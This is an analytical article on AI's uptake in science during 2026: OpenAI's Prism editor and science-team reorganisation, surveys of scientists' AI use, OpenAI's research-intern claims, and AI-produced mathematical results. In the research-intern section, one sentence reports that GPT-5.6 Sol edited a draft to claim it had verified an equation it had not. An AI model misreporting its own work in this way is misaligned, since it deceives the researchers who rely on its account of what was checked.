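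### What Prism did

Many mathematicians and physicists write their papers in LaTeX. They type plain text with commands in it, and a program turns this into formatted pages. Typing `\frac{a}{b}`, for example, produces a fraction. The pages look good, but long equations are tedious to type, and one missing bracket can stop the paper from compiling.

Prism was a browser-based LaTeX editor with GPT-5.2 built in. OpenAI had bought an online editor called Crixet and added the model to it. Anyone with a personal ChatGPT account could use Prism for free, with unlimited projects and co-authors, though OpenAI planned to reserve some of the more powerful features for paying customers.

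A physicist could photograph an equation on a whiteboard and have Prism convert it to LaTeX. She could also ask GPT-5.2 to search for related papers and revise her introduction to take account of them, and it would edit the text directly. In Prism, the model had access to the whole paper, including the equations and references, whereas an ordinary chatbot has only the passages an author pastes into it. GPT-5.2 might therefore detect that a symbol on page 12 no longer matched its definition on page 3.

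Prism is more like the code editor Cursor than like Claude Code, to which Engadget compared it. Cursor put the model inside the editor so that programmers no longer had to copy code to and from a chatbot, and Prism did the same for papers. A LaTeX paper also resembles a program, since it is written as text files that a compiler either turns into the finished product or rejects with an error message.

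The parallel with coding does not extend to checking. A coding agent can run a project's tests to find out whether its changes work, but a paper that compiles may still contain a false theorem or an invented reference. Code is also a programmer's main product, while a paper usually reports work done elsewhere. If writing takes a tenth of a project's time, a tool that halves the writing time shortens the project by only 5%. Many biologists write in Word and would have had no use for a LaTeX editor.

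### The April reorganisation

Weil resigned 80 days after Prism launched. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Bill Peebles, who ran the video app Sora, announced his departure the same day. A spokesperson said OpenAI was moving the science team's work into the groups responsible for models, products and infrastructure, according to Quartz (2026). This makes some sense because the scientists in OpenAI's case studies mostly used the same GPT-5 as everyone else, so improvements to the general model would reach them with or without a science team.

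Quartz also gave a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI was shutting down side projects before a possible stock market listing. OpenAI had withdrawn Sora the month before, when the app was reportedly using about $1 million of computing a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* adds that the company was concentrating on coding and business customers to regain ground from Anthropic, and planned to combine Prism with its web browser and other apps in a "super app".

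Both explanations can be true. A company short of computing power may decide that a free tool for scientists doesn't deserve its own team but still want to sell its models to scientists. OpenAI also treated Prism more gently than Sora, since it moved Prism and the people who built it to another product.

Weil's resignation may have had little to do with science. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) lists eight senior people who had left OpenAI or stepped down by August that year, including the head of safety, the head of enterprise sales and the former chief operating officer.

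Prism seems to have gradually disappeared as a separate product. In July, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offered academics ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, and recommended ChatGPT Work for drafting manuscripts, which had been Prism's purpose. It listed LaTeX among the tools available across ChatGPT and Codex. In November, the product menu on OpenAI's *Science* page included Codex but not Prism. Its absence doesn't prove that OpenAI had closed Prism, and some of Prism's features may have been kept in the other products.

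If so, the outcome casts doubt on the thinking behind Prism, which was Weil's view that scientists needed their own equivalent of an AI code editor. OpenAI ended up offering scientists much the same tools as programmers and office workers, connected to scientific databases and other research software.

### What OpenAI kept and added

OpenAI had said that its science team would pair models with "the right tools, workflows, and collaborations", in a passage reprinted in *News in AI and Science* (2025), from the Hungarian research institute HUN-REN KOKI. The collaborations continued without the team. OpenAI also offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and published new biology benchmarks and the results of a chemistry project with the company Molecule.one.

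In July, OpenAI committed more than $250 million to outside research through 2027, equal to about 2% of the $13.1 billion in revenue it reported for 2025. The commitment includes $50 million for NextGenAI, its programme for research institutions, and its work on the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission.

OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) itemises the Genesis contribution, all of which is access to OpenAI's own products. About 2,000 researchers get $4 million of access to Codex, or roughly $2,000 each. Two large research campaigns get $3 million of access to the models through the API, which lets scientists' own software call them. Participating researchers can also buy up to $10 million of API use for $2.5 million. Altogether, the Department's researchers can get up to $17 million of services, valued at OpenAI's prices, for $2.5 million. This helps the researchers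 and also helps OpenAI win long-term customers.

One of the two campaigns will look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and practical pressures. The other will map which scientific problems AI can advance using existing knowledge, data and computation, and which need new evidence from the physical world. That map could help settle how far the comparison between science and software holds. The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which is far less ambitious than Weil's 25 years of science in five.

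The largest scheme by number of people is ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which OpenAI launched on 29 July with a target of 100,000 free places through 2027. Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues. By 10 August, more than 13,000 people had applied, for up to 65,000 places, and OpenAI decided to fill the first 10,000 by lottery, according to an update to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 and announced 50,000 new grants, awarded first come, first served. Each grant gives ChatGPT Plus to the recipient and up to two colleagues, so the new round could reach 150,000 people.

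OpenAI also started a science blog that month. Its announcement, *Our new blog for science*, promises new results, accounts by scientists and practical methods, including how to check the work and where a method falls short. Such advice would usefully add to the success stories OpenAI published in January, if the blog reports failures as readily as successes.

### Why the break-up is poor evidence about the prediction

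Weil's forecast was about scientists, who can use any company's models, so a physicist who works with Claude or Gemini every day counts towards it however OpenAI organises its staff. OpenAI also broke up the team less than four months into the year, too early to know how the forecast would turn out.

OpenAI might well have broken up the team whether the prediction was on course or failing. It would have wanted to cut costs if scientists were losing interest, and it would have had less need for a separate team if they were quickly taking up the general models. Suppose someone gives the prediction a 50% chance of coming true, and thinks a break-up is 30% likely if it is on course and 40% likely if it is failing. News of the break-up should lower her estimate only to 43% (0.15 / 0.35). Someone who thinks success made a break-up more likely should instead raise her estimate by a similarly small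 amount.

The money that followed is equally ambiguous. A company may give scientists free access because they are enthusiastic or because too few of them are paying. The 13,000 applications are slightly better evidence, since they show that researchers wanted the product. But people apply for free subscriptions and then use them only occasionally, and Weil's claim was about heavy use.

### The AI research intern

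OpenAI's plan to automate its own research, which Weil had described as parallel to his work, had public deadlines. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In July 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

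On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had met the first target, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Later that month, Altman told a developer conference, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

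The claim is plausible under that definition, which is easy to satisfy because it doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They presumably fail more often on tasks that take days. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and probably choose tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate across all their work would be lower.

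An AI intern can be useful even if it fails more than half the time. Delegating a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success saves 83 minutes on average, so delegating is worthwhile if writing the instructions and checking the result take less time than that. This assumes that the researcher notices every failure, which is optimistic, because GPT-5.6 Sol once edited a draft to say that it had verified an equation when it had not.

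By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, as Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. This doesn't mean that research was going four times as fast. OpenAI cautioned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), classed agent use as an input to research and measured outputs, such as experiments, separately. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

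The 2028 target remains open. OpenAI says it is making strong progress, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of the risks and hopes for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Even complete success would be weak evidence for Weil's forecast. Experiments on AI models run on computers, so AI research has many of the advantages that made programming suitable for agents, which most laboratory science lacks.

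### Weil after OpenAI

On 26 June, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted Weil's *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (2026), a talk for founders in its start-up programme. The post calls him OpenAI's former head of science, but a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery*, which appears to summarise the same talk, describes him as still in the job. He therefore probably gave the talk before he left, so it may not reflect his views in June.

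Weil repeated his rule that models master a task within six to twelve months of first managing it, and said frontier science was at the stage where a model is "wrong most of the time" but shows glimpses of ability. If he was speaking in early 2026, then by his rule models should become good at frontier science between the middle of 2026 and early 2027. He also combined his earlier ideas about simulations and robotic laboratories into a loop in which the robots' results would guide the model's next simulations.

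Weil then founded Warp Sciences to build part of this. The company came out of stealth on 22 October with $215 million from investors, at a valuation of $865 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was among the investors, which suggests he left on good terms.

Warp wants to refine drug molecules that others discover, using an automated laboratory in the United States. When researchers find a promising molecule, chemists often make hundreds or thousands of variants to improve its effect and reduce its side effects. American drug companies have long sent this work to Chinese firms, which are cheaper and faster. Warp's chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves while they work, to record data for training the company's own models.

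At the launch, Weil said that frontier models were "not yet changing the world" in drug chemistry as they were in software engineering and mathematics, because the field depended much more on experiments and the models needed to see data from them. Nearly ten months into 2026, he was saying that the comparison with software did not yet hold for this field. He had a commercial reason to stress the gap, since Warp is selling a way to fill it. But the remark counts against his forecast, and it agrees with what the Liverpool chemist Andy Cooper, who had no commercial stake, told *MIT Technology Review* in January.

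## How many scientists use AI, and how heavily?

By 2026 most scientists used AI at least occasionally, but in most surveys only a quarter to a third used it every day. Weil expected heavy use to be normal by about January 2027. OpenAI can see how often people use ChatGPT and for what, but the figures it published leave out most of the information needed to check his forecast.

### What OpenAI counted

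In January 2026 OpenAI reported that weekly messages to ChatGPT on advanced science and mathematics had grown by 47% during 2025, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million. The company randomly sampled the year's anonymised conversations and counted a message as advanced if it was oriented towards research and took graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer competently.

The 1.3 million people who sent these messages in a typical week made up about 0.16% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. They averaged about 6.5 messages a week, but use may have varied widely. The average would be the same if a tenth of them (130,000 people) sent 40 messages a week and the rest (more than a million) averaged fewer than three.

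The count also misses some of what these people do with ChatGPT, so they use it more heavily than the headline figures imply. They send about 3.5 times as many messages in total as a typical user, and they ask for a general overview of a topic nine times a week. That is more than the 6.5 messages counted as advanced, so at least some of the overview requests must fall outside that definition.

OpenAI's definition applies to messages, not people, so the count mixes working scientists with students and engineers. OpenAI gave the number of users only for January 2026, so the 47% increase could reflect more people or more messages from the same people.

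In July 2026 OpenAI was still quoting the same user and message numbers. At the previous year's rate of growth, weekly messages would have passed 10 million by then. OpenAI probably reused its January count, though growth may have stopped. Either way, the figures describe the start of 2026 and can't show what changed during the year.

### What scientists report

Two academic publishers surveyed researchers in the summer of 2025 and got similar results. Wiley's August survey had 2,430 respondents (*AI Adoption Jumps to 84 Among Researchers*, 2025). Of these, 84% used AI tools, up from 57% in 2024, but only 62% used them for research and publication tasks, up from 45% (Digital Scholarship, 2025). Elsevier's survey had 3,234 respondents in 113 countries. Its *Researcher of the Future* reports that 84% had used AI and 58% had used it for work, up from 37% in early 2024. In each survey, about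 a quarter of respondents had used AI but not for research or work.

These results show fast growth before Weil made his forecast, but not how heavy the use was.

Nature later polled scientists on how often they used AI. It posted the poll on its website, on social media and in its newsletter, and had published the results by early June 2026. Of the 1,907 scientists who answered, 25% used AI in their research every day, 26% weekly and 15% monthly, while 34% never used it.

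A Russian survey found somewhat higher use. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026) reports that the Higher School of Economics, a university in Moscow, surveyed about 1,200 scientists and found that 85% used AI. It also reports that 68% of scientists used generative services, such as chatbots, at least weekly, including 35% who used them daily. These are probably percentages of AI users, not of all the scientists, because the article describes the other 32% as users too and so doesn't count the 15% who don't use AI. If so, about 58% of all the scientists used generative services at least weekly, and about 30% used them daily.

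PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) describes a smaller survey of public policy researchers, in which a third used a general-purpose AI assistant daily. The highest daily figure comes from *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Codreanu, Imas and other researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Nearly half of the scientists they surveyed used some form of AI every day.

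An older survey provides a baseline. In June 2024, Marina Chugunova and colleagues invited all employees of the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two large German research organisations, to take part, and 6,215 researchers completed it. 190researchblog's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* describes these respondents as broadly representative of the two organisations.

| Who answered | When | Number | Use AI at all | At least weekly | Daily |
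|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck and Fraunhofer researchers | June 2024 | 6,215 | 78% | Not given | 26% |
| Scientists in 75 countries (open poll) | Published by June 2026 | 1,907 | 66% | 51% | 25% |
| Russian scientists | Published July 2026 | About 1,200 | 85% | About 57% | About 29% |
| Public policy researchers | April–May 2026 | 322 | 84% | Nearly two-thirds | A third |
| Scientists in the Google and MIT study | Published September 2026 | Over 600 | Not given | Not given | Nearly half |

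The German researchers were already using AI daily in 2024 at about the rate Nature found in 2026, so Nature's 25% is not evidence of a rise. Use may still have grown, because Max Planck and Fraunhofer employ many technically skilled people who may have been ahead of other scientists. None of the five surveys repeated a question with similar people, so together they show roughly how common daily use was in 2026 but not how fast it was growing.

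The largest survey of 2026, for which Springer Nature collected 10,480 responses from 117 countries in March, asked about frequent use of AI for particular tasks. According to its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), nearly 50% of respondents often used AI to gather information and edit text. The release also reports about 48% for researchers with less than three years' experience and 34% for those with at least 20 years. These figures are consistent only if mid-career researchers use AI more than either group, or if the release combined the two tasks in different ways. The result is also hard to compare with those of other surveys without a definition of "frequent".

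### Using AI without liking it

Many scientists in Nature's poll used AI despite disliking it. Nearly 48% felt negative about AI and 30% positive. About 63% thought the risks of using tools such as language models to analyse data and literature outweighed the benefits. Yet nearly 60% felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI in their work.

Alexander Gibson, a PhD candidate at the Queensland University of Technology in Australia, told Nature that people who wanted "to stay in the fight" had no choice but to adopt some AI tools. He had used a language model to extract data from PDF articles for his research on clinical prediction models. This made the project feasible, because the extraction would have been too laborious to do by hand. But the language model made mistakes, and he did not think the quality of the work had improved.

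Weil had said that scientists who weren't using AI heavily would be missing an opportunity. Most of Nature's respondents seem to have feared something like this, even though only 23% thought AI tools were having a positive impact on research. Fear of being left behind can lead people to adopt a tool quickly, but it is weak evidence that the tool is useful, because that fear depends largely on what people believe their colleagues are doing.

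### Why the results differ

Some of the differences come from who chose to answer. Liao, Shan and Chatterji reported in *Science at the Frontier* (November 2026) that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three work for OpenAI, and everyone they studied had enrolled in the company's free ChatGPT plan for academics. Their question differed from Nature's, but much of the gap between 98% and 23% probably reflects the kind of scientist who enrols.

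A survey can overstate AI use if users are even modestly more likely to answer it. Suppose that 40% of scientists use AI every week, and that they are twice as likely as the others to respond. Of every 140 responses, 80 would come from weekly users, or 57%. The direction of the bias is harder to guess in an open poll such as Nature's, because people who strongly dislike AI also have a reason to respond.

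Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, conducted in February and March 2026. 81% said they had used generative AI to help with research at some point, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Anthropic had recruited them for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts, which would have appealed most to people curious about AI, so the share of all quantitative social scientists who used coding agents that often was probably even lower. However, the question covered only agents that run from the command line, so it missed anyone who used agents solely through a desktop app.

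*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) cites a nationally representative survey of academic scientists in which 65% used AI in research at least some of the time. The cited survey included few trainees and junior scientists, who tend to use AI more, so the share among all researchers may have been higher.

Weil was talking about language models, but the Nature and German surveys asked about AI tools of any kind. Irene Kaplow, a computational biologist whom Nature interviewed, often uses Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic mutations. A scientist who used AlphaGenome every day would count as a daily AI user even if she never used a chatbot. The broader definition probably doesn't raise the reported usage much, because general-purpose models made up 76% of the tools that researchers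 mentioned in Springer Nature's survey.

### What published papers show

Estimates based on published papers are far lower than those from surveys. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 1.5% of all publications in 2024 used or customised a foundation model, a large pretrained model that people can adapt to many tasks, up from 0.06% in 2016. The researchers compiled a list of 1,629 such models and found 522,248 papers that cited at least one. They used a language model to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether the scientists had used the cited model or only mentioned it, and then corrected for errors in the classifications.

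Image models accounted for nearly half of this use in 2024, and language models for 29%. Multiplying 29% by 1.5% suggests that about one paper in 230 reported using a language model as part of its method.

This is compatible with surveys in which most scientists use AI. A biologist who has a model sort 10,000 patient notes into categories should report and cite it, because another scientist would need that information to repeat the work, but she has no reason to mention asking ChatGPT why her plotting script keeps crashing. Surveys count both uses, while Trišović and colleagues were looking for the first kind. They would also have missed models that scientists used without citing them, and their data end a year before Weil's forecast.

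Stanford HAI reports higher numbers in its 2026 index because it counts AI-related publications instead of looking for evidence that scientists used AI. In 2025 these publications made up 5.8% of papers in the physical sciences, 6.5% in the life sciences and 8.8% in earth science. The total for the natural sciences grew by 26% in a year to about 80,000. A paper that proposes a new machine-learning method for forecasting rain counts towards this total, even if its authors wrote the text and code without AI.

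Counting the papers that acknowledge AI use doesn't measure everyday use either. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 5.2 million papers, which found AI-assisted writing rising sharply in every discipline, especially physics. Far fewer scientists admitted to using AI than appeared to be using it, although most journals require disclosure.

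### Differences between fields and tasks

AI use is highest among researchers who work mainly with text, data or code. Trišović and colleagues found that foundation models were used in 38% of the linguistics papers they examined from 2024, 19% of those in computer science and 4.3% of those in engineering. Linguists can apply a language model directly to the language they study. In chemistry and biology, use was low but more than doubling every year, and models built for biological data were the most common.

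Use of agents varies just as much between groups. In Anthropic's survey, 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists regularly used a coding agent, but only 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers did. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used one, more than twice the share among tenured professors. People with typically male names were also more than twice as likely to use one as people with typically female names, and the gap remained when Anthropic compared researchers in the same discipline at the same career stage.

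Weil expected more scientists to use AI once companies built models into the programs that scientists already used. In the summer of 2025, few scientists used AI this way, even among those who wrote code. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who wrote code, mostly at American universities and many of them students. Among those who used AI for programming, 515 used it through a web browser and only 100 through a plug-in for their programming software. ChatGPT was the main tool for 391 of 609 respondents, while nine named Claude Code and eight named Cursor. About as many of the scientists surveyed used AI for most or all of their research programming as had never tried it or had stopped using it.

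Agents became much better after that summer, but scientists seem to have been slow to adopt them, at least in public. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* looked for signs of Claude Code in scientists' public GitHub work. The share was highest among economists and other social scientists, at up to 3.4%, compared with about 1.4% in mathematics and environmental science. These are minimum figures because many scientists keep their code private until they publish.

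How scientists appear to use AI models depends partly on which company's records you look at. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's January data, scientists and engineers used ChatGPT most for writing and communication and least for analysis and calculation. Liao and colleagues later found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

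Anthropic found a different pattern when it analysed 207,049 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026). Researchers were analysing data in about a third of the sessions with Claude (33.7%) and nearly half of those with Claude Code (48.1%), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The two companies may attract different scientists. They also counted different things, and one long Claude Code session might do the work of dozens of ChatGPT messages.

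The records also measure the use of AI for ideas differently, since OpenAI's figure is a share of people and Anthropic's finding concerns a share of sessions. Xu (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reports that more than two-thirds of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, says that researchers seldom used Claude to come up with ideas, although they ranked this among their most important activities. These findings seem to disagree, but both would fit a scientist who discusses one idea a month with a model and has it edit text every day.

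Anthropic also had a language model rate how well AI could in theory perform each research task. Relative to the time they spent on each task, scientists used Claude two to four times as much as average for the highest-rated fifth of tasks and hardly used it for the lowest-rated fifth, which included most physical work. This limits how much laboratory scientists can use AI. A biologist who spends four days a week at the bench may rely on AI for everything she does on the fifth day and still look like a light user compared with an economist.

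### Is heavy use normal yet?

Weil did not define "heavily", but he compared scientists with programmers. In mid-2025, about half of the professional developers in Stack Overflow's survey used AI every day. Only the Google and MIT study found nearly as high a share among scientists. In the other surveys from 2026, between a quarter and a third of scientists used it daily.

Daily use can also be light, since one question a day would count. Xu reports that 1,819 scientists on OpenAI's academic plan sent more than 580,000 messages, or about 320 each. The plan opened on 29 July and the study came out on 6 November, so if all the messages date from that period, the average scientist sent at least 22 a week. That is more than three times the average in OpenAI's January figures, although those included only advanced messages. The scientists on the academic plan had sought it out and were getting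 the best models free, whereas in Springer Nature's survey only 11% of researchers had institutional funding for their main AI tool.

Even the most active users rarely gave AI large tasks. OpenAI estimated in July that nearly 7% of requests from the top fifth of users in each field involved work that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for everyone else.

Between 15% and 34% of scientists never use AI, according to the 2026 surveys that asked. Scientists who don't use it heavily are still common, except perhaps in computer science and parts of economics. Most of this evidence dates from the first half of 2026, and Weil's deadline is January 2027. The share of daily users in Nature's poll would have to double in about eight months to reach what it had been among programmers. The Google and MIT result makes that conceivable, but no survey has yet recorded such a rise.

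## What did AI solve in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026?

AI began making game-changing discoveries in mathematics within four months of Weil saying, in January, that he didn't think models were ready for them. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. By the end of November, AI systems had also resolved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven.

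A sign of progress had come in February. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems set by leading specialists. The model solved about half of them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Experts reviewed its answers and asked it to expand some, but did not suggest how to prove anything.

### The unit-distance problem

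The problem solved in May was how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n when n is large. A three-by-three grid has six horizontal pairs and six vertical ones, for a total of 12.

Larger grids do better if you choose a different distance as the unit. In a grid with spacing 1, a knight's move in chess covers a distance of √5, because 1² + 2² = 5. A point in the middle of the grid has eight others a knight's move away, but only four at distance 1. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √5 turns every knight's move into a unit distance. The number 65 is even better, because it is a sum of two squares in two ways (1² + 8² and 4² + 7²). These are the counts for a grid of 100 by 100 points:

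| Distance used as the unit | Neighbours of an inner point | Pairs among the 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19,800 |
| √5 | 8 | 38,808 |
| √65 | 16 | 72,144 |
| √1105 | 32 | 98,176 |

Each additional prime that is a sum of two squares, such as 5, 13 or 17, doubles the number of neighbours (65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17). But the distances also get longer, so the grid needs more points to make use of them. Erdős showed that the best choice gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows.

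Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Noga Alon, one of the mathematicians who reviewed the AI's solution, believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Their best upper bound, proved in 1984, was that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3).

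OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that its model had disproved the conjecture. The model had proved that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n, n points can be arranged with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. The proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon found one. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) gives Sawin's exponent as 1.014114, still well below the upper bound of 4/3.

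This makes no difference for any number of points you could draw. At n = 10,000, n^0.014 is only about 1.14, while the grid in the table has nearly ten times as many pairs as points. But n raised to a fixed power eventually exceeds n raised to a power that shrinks as n grows, and Erdős had conjectured that no fixed power was possible.

### How the new construction works

Mathematicians can treat the points of Erdős's grid as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is not prime, because (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5. Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is at distance 1 from zero because 3² + 4² = 5². Each prime that factors this way gives new steps of length 1.

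Erdős used more and more primes in a single number system, whereas the model fixed the set of primes and used larger and larger number systems, in which those primes split into more and more factors. Each number in one of these systems has f coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in a plane. The construction takes a grid of such numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of zero, then keeps only one coordinate of each. These systems have the special property that a number with size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so a unit step can't carry a point far outside the region.

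Suppose the number of points, n, grows like A^f, and the number of unit steps from a typical point grows like B^f, with A and B fixed and above 1. Then the number of pairs is about A^f × B^f, or n^(1 + log B / log A). The gain in the exponent, log B / log A, stays the same as f grows.

B is hard to keep above 1 because, in most sequences of number systems, the numbers become sparser as f grows, which cancels the gain. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build infinite sequences in which this doesn't happen. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that follows a single prime, 101, through such a sequence. The resulting exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

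The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex to improve the presentation.

### Why people had missed it

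Thomas Bloom thinks finding the construction required an unlikely combination. A mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, think it worthwhile to generalise Erdős's grid to other number systems, and know enough number theory to complete the construction.

According to Sawin, the natural generalisation is to pick one larger number system and use more and more primes, as Erdős did. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever system you pick, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had also thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

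Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who reviewed the AI's proof could have found a counterexample themselves in about the time they spent reviewing it, if someone had assembled them to look for one. But without the AI's proof, nobody would have had a reason to assemble them.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that another AI system, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, later arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution after 15 rounds of exploration. The system carried partial results and failed attempts forward between rounds. This suggests that the discovery did not depend on one company's model. But the researchers chose the problem knowing that AI could solve it, which no one knew when OpenAI's model attempted it.

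### From graph colouring to fluids

Google DeepMind also published work the same week. Its agent solved nine open Erdős problems, using a language model to propose proof strategies and Lean to check each step, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

According to an article that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, a tiny social media post announced in July that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture concerned maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). It held that if such a map multiplies every area or volume by the same nonzero factor, another polynomial map must undo it, as the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) does in this example.

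On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, the units of text it charges for. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve.

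One of the ten concerns groups of people in which every pair is joined by a coloured line. With two colours, any group of six must contain three people joined by lines of a single colour, and with three colours, any group of 17 must. Erdős had asked how fast the smallest group size that guarantees such a trio grows as you add colours, and the model proved that it grows faster than any exponential.

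The model also constructed the first known group that isn't sofic. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and a group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets of objects can imitate it as closely as you like. The ten results also included an exponentially better limit on how many messages an error-correcting code can hold, and a proof that certain problems about lattices (regular grids in many dimensions) are hard to solve even approximately. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on such problems being hard.

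The first Millennium problem came in September and concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth under these equations, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. No real fluid does this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize version allows an outside force to act on the fluid, provided the force is also smooth.

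OpenAI proved that a blow-up can happen. According to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once for some 88 hours and put the cost in the millions of dollars. That is roughly a century of agent time. The model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released.

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the proof used "forcing", an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just used it to obtain a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of how its effort began. In November, he and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

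### From two-thirds of the zeros to the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, the function's important zeros, the points in a certain vertical strip of the complex plane where it equals zero, all lie on the line with real part ½ (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The further a zero could be from that line, the more the number of primes below x could differ from the standard estimate.

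Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, described how a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that this brought a full proof no closer. The result put no limit on where the other zeros might be.

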